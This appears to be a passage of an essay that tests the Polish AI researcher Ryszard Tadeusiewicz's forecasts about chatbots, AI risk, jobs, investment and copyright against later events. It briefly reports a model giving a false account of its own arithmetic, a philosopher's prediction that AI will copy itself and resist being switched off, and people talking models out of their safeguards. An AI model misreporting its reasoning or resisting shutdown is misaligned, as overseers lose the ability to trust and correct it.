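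Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz correctly report the letter's call for a six-month pause, but they call the letter naive and think it shows a lack of sound knowledge of what AI techniques and text generators are. They name the businessman Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories. They don't mention Russell or Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the text, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter's first reference is the paper by Bender and Gebru from which Tadeusiewicz took the term "stochastic parrot".

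The charge of naivety is more justified when applied to the timetable. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would help create the political will for them. On the technology, however, Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz partly agree with the letter, which describes systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". In their passage on regulation, they say it is too much to expect developers to build systems whose working principles people can check. They suggest that a user could instead ask the system for its reasons, but the answer may not describe what the program did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic shows.

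### Warnings from the people who built it

Hinton and Bengio are the hardest cases for Tadeusiewicz's argument. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks, Tadeusiewicz's own field. Bengio signed the 2023 letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was concerned partly because many copies of a model can share at once what each has learned, which people cannot do. Later that month both men signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Refleksje* appeared five months later and mentions neither of them. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton again warned that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, Radio Kraków reported.

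A defender of Tadeusiewicz could reply that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it will affect the world. Those effects also depend on economics, law and politics, in which a specialist in neural networks has no special training. Builders have often been wrong about the future, as the Dartmouth participants were in Tadeusiewicz's account. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still at work, and Radio Kraków's *Sztuczna inteligencja* page describes a new tool from AGH, Tadeusiewicz's university, that helps them diagnose faster. Experts also disagree with one another, and LeCun, for example, considers the fear of extinction misplaced.

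This is a good reason not to accept Hinton's forecast on authority. But it applies equally to Tadeusiewicz, because his claim that AI poses no threat to humanity is also a forecast, and decades of building medical systems do not make him an expert on it. It also weakens his complaint about Hawking, because if builders have no special authority on AI's long-term effects, an astrophysicist's lack of building experience matters much less, and the argument about self-improving machines should be answered on its merits.

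### Other Polish academics

The philosopher Jan Hartman is close to the kind of commentator Tadeusiewicz has in mind. In an interview with Radio Kraków in autumn 2024, Hartman called AI an "absolute catastrophe" and defended his phrase about the end of man as the lord of creation. He predicted that, without anyone intending harm, AI would copy itself, resist being switched off and produce "wild" entities outside human control. He compared Poland's draft law on AI to an attempt to regulate the internet in 1992. He gave no technical account of how AI would escape control, so Tadeusiewicz's demand for expertise is partly justified here.

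Marciniak, dean of mathematics, physics and informatics at the University of Gdańsk, is closer to Tadeusiewicz. He told naTemat.pl that alarming statements from AI companies tend to coincide with new model launches and may be clever marketing, though he accepts that the models can be dangerous. His suspicion could apply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's Polish chief scientist, who wrote in an essay on the pace of AI that he fears nobody is prepared (Money.pl, *Nikt nie jest przygotowany*, 2026). It applies much less to Hinton, who quit his job at Google before he began his warnings.

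Others worry about more immediate harm. In *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"), Czarnecka (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who is critical of the media noise around AI. The interview also includes a warning that people can already use AI models quite effectively to attack computer systems, and can talk some models out of their safeguards. In a Radio Kraków conversation about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, Bartosz Zieliński, who directs the Jagiellonian University's AI centre, said that people should pay more attention to protecting themselves against AI. He works on AI in the same city as Tadeusiewicz, and his concern is much the same as that in the security pages of *Nauka*.

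## What he expected from the technology, and what has happened since

Tadeusiewicz made few forecasts precise enough to test. In April 2022 he told an audience that machines would soon overtake people intellectually, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. In 2023 he and Iszkowski wrote that most investment in AI would go to China, which was wrong. His remarks on the future of ChatGPT are mostly doubts, with no dates or numbers.

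### Before ChatGPT

In Academia's 2011 interview, *I've Churned My Lump of Butter*, he said that computers would always be faster than brains, because processors perform billions of operations a second and nerve cells only hundreds. He still considered brains better at creating a scientific theory or a piece of music "from seemingly nothing".

He also told a cautionary tale about the General Problem Solver, a program designed by Herbert Simon, J.C. Shaw and Allen Newell to answer any question. He said it never solved a single problem, which is too harsh, since it solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. He also placed it in the early 1970s, more than a decade too late. But he had seen AI researchers promise a universal machine before, which may partly explain his coolness towards ChatGPT.

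In an undated Radio Kraków interview, Tadeusiewicz said that only a human could devise an entirely new type of car. The interview probably dates from about 2015 or later, since one of the children's stories he discusses in it appeared in *Poznaj domowe urządzenia* ("Get to know household appliances"; Tadeusiewicz, 2015). The AI proofs of 2026 make it hard to maintain that only people can invent, although a proof is easier to check than a car.

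In the same interview he expected robots to move into the homes of old and disabled people, and said the robots would need morality as well as intelligence. A lonely person in pain might ask a robot for a fatal dose of medicine. This problem arose with chatbots first. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old American sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son before he killed himself. OpenAI denies responsibility.

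Tadeusiewicz made his boldest forecast seven months before ChatGPT's release. In the lecture slides *Rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* ("The development of artificial intelligence"), dated 27 April 2022, he wrote that AI machines would "undoubtedly" soon overtake people intellectually (Tadeusiewicz, 2022). He based this on the progress of chess programs and on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He considered fears of a direct threat to people mistaken, though he advised prudence, and he dismissed Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, as someone who had not worked on AI.

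He didn't define "soon" or "intellectually", so nobody can say exactly when the forecast comes true. The forecast fits AI's performance in mathematics in 2026 well and its performance in office work less well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

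In the lecture, Tadeusiewicz also described AI as an archipelago of methods with little in common and no direct route between them. Neural networks, expert systems, language processing and dialogue systems were separate islands. This description has aged badly, because large language models are neural networks that process language, hold conversations and give expert advice, so one method now covers much of the field. His remark that a complete theory of neural networks was still a distant prospect remains true.

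### Chat models as professional tools

Eighteen months after the lecture, Tadeusiewicz called ChatGPT a version of AI for people who are curious about novelties but have no specific knowledge. He wanted the discussion to move to professional applications, because those matter to the economy and society. He wrote that a computer will write anything on any subject, but asked whether that would be of any use. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz called the free ChatGPT a marketing version. Near the end of their article, they called ChatGPT a "blind alley" and contrasted it with real AI, which companies were developing and using regardless.

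He was right that professional uses would matter more, but he expected them to come from a different kind of AI, and many came from the models behind the chatbots. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell other businesses access to their models. A software firm or a law office adds its own instructions and documents, and often tools that let the model search files or run programs. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

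In *Nauka*, the two authors complained that AI had no measure comparable to IQ, so any company could call its product AI. They noted that testers were using exams written for people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) instead tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. The agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

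In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fails on more than half of the projects, but a technology that can do two-fifths of such paid work is not a blind alley. This is the clearest evidence against any claim about ChatGPT's future that he put his name to.

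Specialised AI of the kind he prefers has also done well. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. His advice to pay attention to such systems was good, but he could have given it without dismissing chatbots.

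Tadeusiewicz also feared that a flood of self-made specialists would stop, or at least slow, the development of useful applications. Nobody can know how fast the field would have moved without them. Public excitement probably helped on balance, because it attracted customers and investors.

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have had a problem much like the one he feared. People with little expertise sent its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, convincing AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist, and volunteers had to check each one. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. A few months earlier, he had welcomed reports of dozens of genuine faults that a skilled researcher had found with AI tools. The difference was the user's competence, as Tadeusiewicz would have expected.

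### Larger models and better training

On the size of models, Tadeusiewicz wrote only that "there are those who believe" further growth will keep producing effects as spectacular as ChatGPT's first appearance. He distanced himself from this belief but did not predict that it would prove wrong.

Oddly, his reference for the term "large language model" is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), one of the best-known arguments for the belief. In it, Wei and colleagues reported that some skills, such as adding multi-digit numbers, were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps resulted from how the skills were scored. If a sum earns a point only when every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump.

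OpenAI's results from February 2025 show how much a model's size contributes to its performance. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model so far, and published scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 9.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small, cheap model, solved 87.3 per cent because OpenAI had trained it to reason.

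In this kind of training, the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, and training adjusts the network to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek isolated the effect of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) by applying it to an existing model without making the model larger. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

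Developers then applied similar training to agents. An agent takes an action, such as running code, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes repeating this for hours. This takes a great deal of computing power, so scale still matters, though no longer mainly as the size of the network. Epoch AI estimated the growth in the world's capacity to run agents up to the middle of 2026 in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026).

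Tadeusiewicz's sentence can be read two ways. He may have doubted that adding parameters would be enough, in which case the AIME scores support him, or he may have doubted that gains as striking as the first ChatGPT would continue, in which case he was wrong. Others also expected too little. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that even AI experts had been too cautious.

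### Jobs

His views on employment changed between 2022 and 2023, and he did not explain why. In the lecture, Tadeusiewicz said the real problem with AI was rising unemployment, because AI was causing an "explosion" of automation. He mentioned a robot tax as one of various "strange" remedies and doubted it would be the final answer. In the trade monthly, he wrote instead about the jobs AI would create and the young people who wanted to study it because it promised the best future.

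His evidence was the garbled World Economic Forum forecast, which comes from *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*. Swapping the year and number was a smaller error than leaving out the 85 million jobs that the Forum expected to disappear as machines took over tasks. Subtracting those from the 97 million new jobs leaves a net gain of 12 million. AI was only one cause of these changes.

The forecast was also out of date. In its 2023 edition, published five months before his article, the Forum expected 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost ones by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. In the 2025 edition, it again expected a net gain, of 78 million jobs by 2030. The forecasts are weak support for any claim about AI and jobs because they rely on surveys of employers' plans and changed direction twice in five years.

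American data from late 2026 show neither mass unemployment nor a general boom. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023. The bank also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

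Young programmers have more reason to worry than his remark about students suggests. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly a fifth since late 2022, while employment of older developers had not fallen. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may account for some of the fall.

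### Investment, chips and China

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz were sceptical of consultants' forecasts that the AI market would grow by almost 40 per cent a year. They argued that simple extrapolation often fails because growth depends on factors that nobody has yet thought of. They named politics, the cost of complying with regulation, and the capacity to manufacture chips, since the main factories for NVIDIA's processors were in Taiwan.

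Extrapolation did fail, but because it underestimated growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about 410 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune listed them that October, total about 740 billion, some 80 per cent more. Spending, unlike income, doesn't prove that the market will be profitable.

The two were right to look at physical limits. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) describes shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and long waits for connections to the electricity grid. They did not foresee the problem with electricity. Their article mentions electricity only as something people could cut off to stop warring AI systems.

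They stated without qualification that China had led the world in AI since 2021, thanks to government incentives for private firms, and would receive most of the investment. This was already doubtful at the time. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* put private AI investment in 2022 at 47.4 billion dollars in the United States and 13.4 billion in China. For 2024 the figures were 109.1 billion and 9.3 billion. State funding narrows the gap but does not close it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China does lead in models that anyone can download and run.

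Their concerns about European law held up better. They warned that the European Parliament's June 2023 definition of an AI system was so broad that it might cover an air-conditioning thermostat, and that courts would need expert witnesses to apply it. The final AI Act of 2024 has a narrower definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output. The European Commission still had to issue guidelines in February 2025 to explain it.

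### Copyright and Wikipedia

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz foresaw a "moral problem" that would require legal intervention. AI companies were taking text and photographs that people had spent years producing, without payment, and the two wondered what this material was worth. Their main example was Wikipedia, whose unpaid contributors had written more than 60 million articles in 335 languages. Anyone may reuse the articles if they name the source, but a language model does not keep a record of its sources. The two added that Google had once been forced to pay for mere links to websites.

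Courts have only partly settled whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that September to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book. In another case in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but thought that unlicensed training would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

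European courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a London court held that an image generator did not, and a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. European Union law lets companies analyse works that are lawfully available online unless the owners object, but authors and companies dispute how far this permission covers generative AI. In 2026 the legal position still depended on the country and on how a company had obtained the works.

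The two also reported fears that AI would "kill" Wikipedia and other sites by giving users the information directly. The sites would lose visitors and then advertising income. Wikipedia, as they note, carries no advertisements, so it risks a shortage of donors and new editors instead. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. That loss is real but far from fatal, and the expectation that AI companies would pay nobody has also proved too pessimistic. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers that pay for a fast, organised feed of its articles, though the articles remain free.

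Journalists, novelists, screenwriters and copywriters feared that AI would first absorb their work and then replace them. The two remarked that AI would produce at least a few "new" screenplays from hundreds of existing ones. American screenwriters won some protection that autumn, when their union's contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer. Copywriters have no such contract, and Goldman Sachs lists marketing among the fields where AI is already reducing employment.

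Ownership of machine-made work is the most settled of these questions. The two noted an early decision that an AI system cannot be an author and hold rights in what it produces. American courts have since confirmed this, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture his program had made. The US Copyright Office also holds that typing a request does not by itself make the user an author, although people can own what they add or rearrange themselves.
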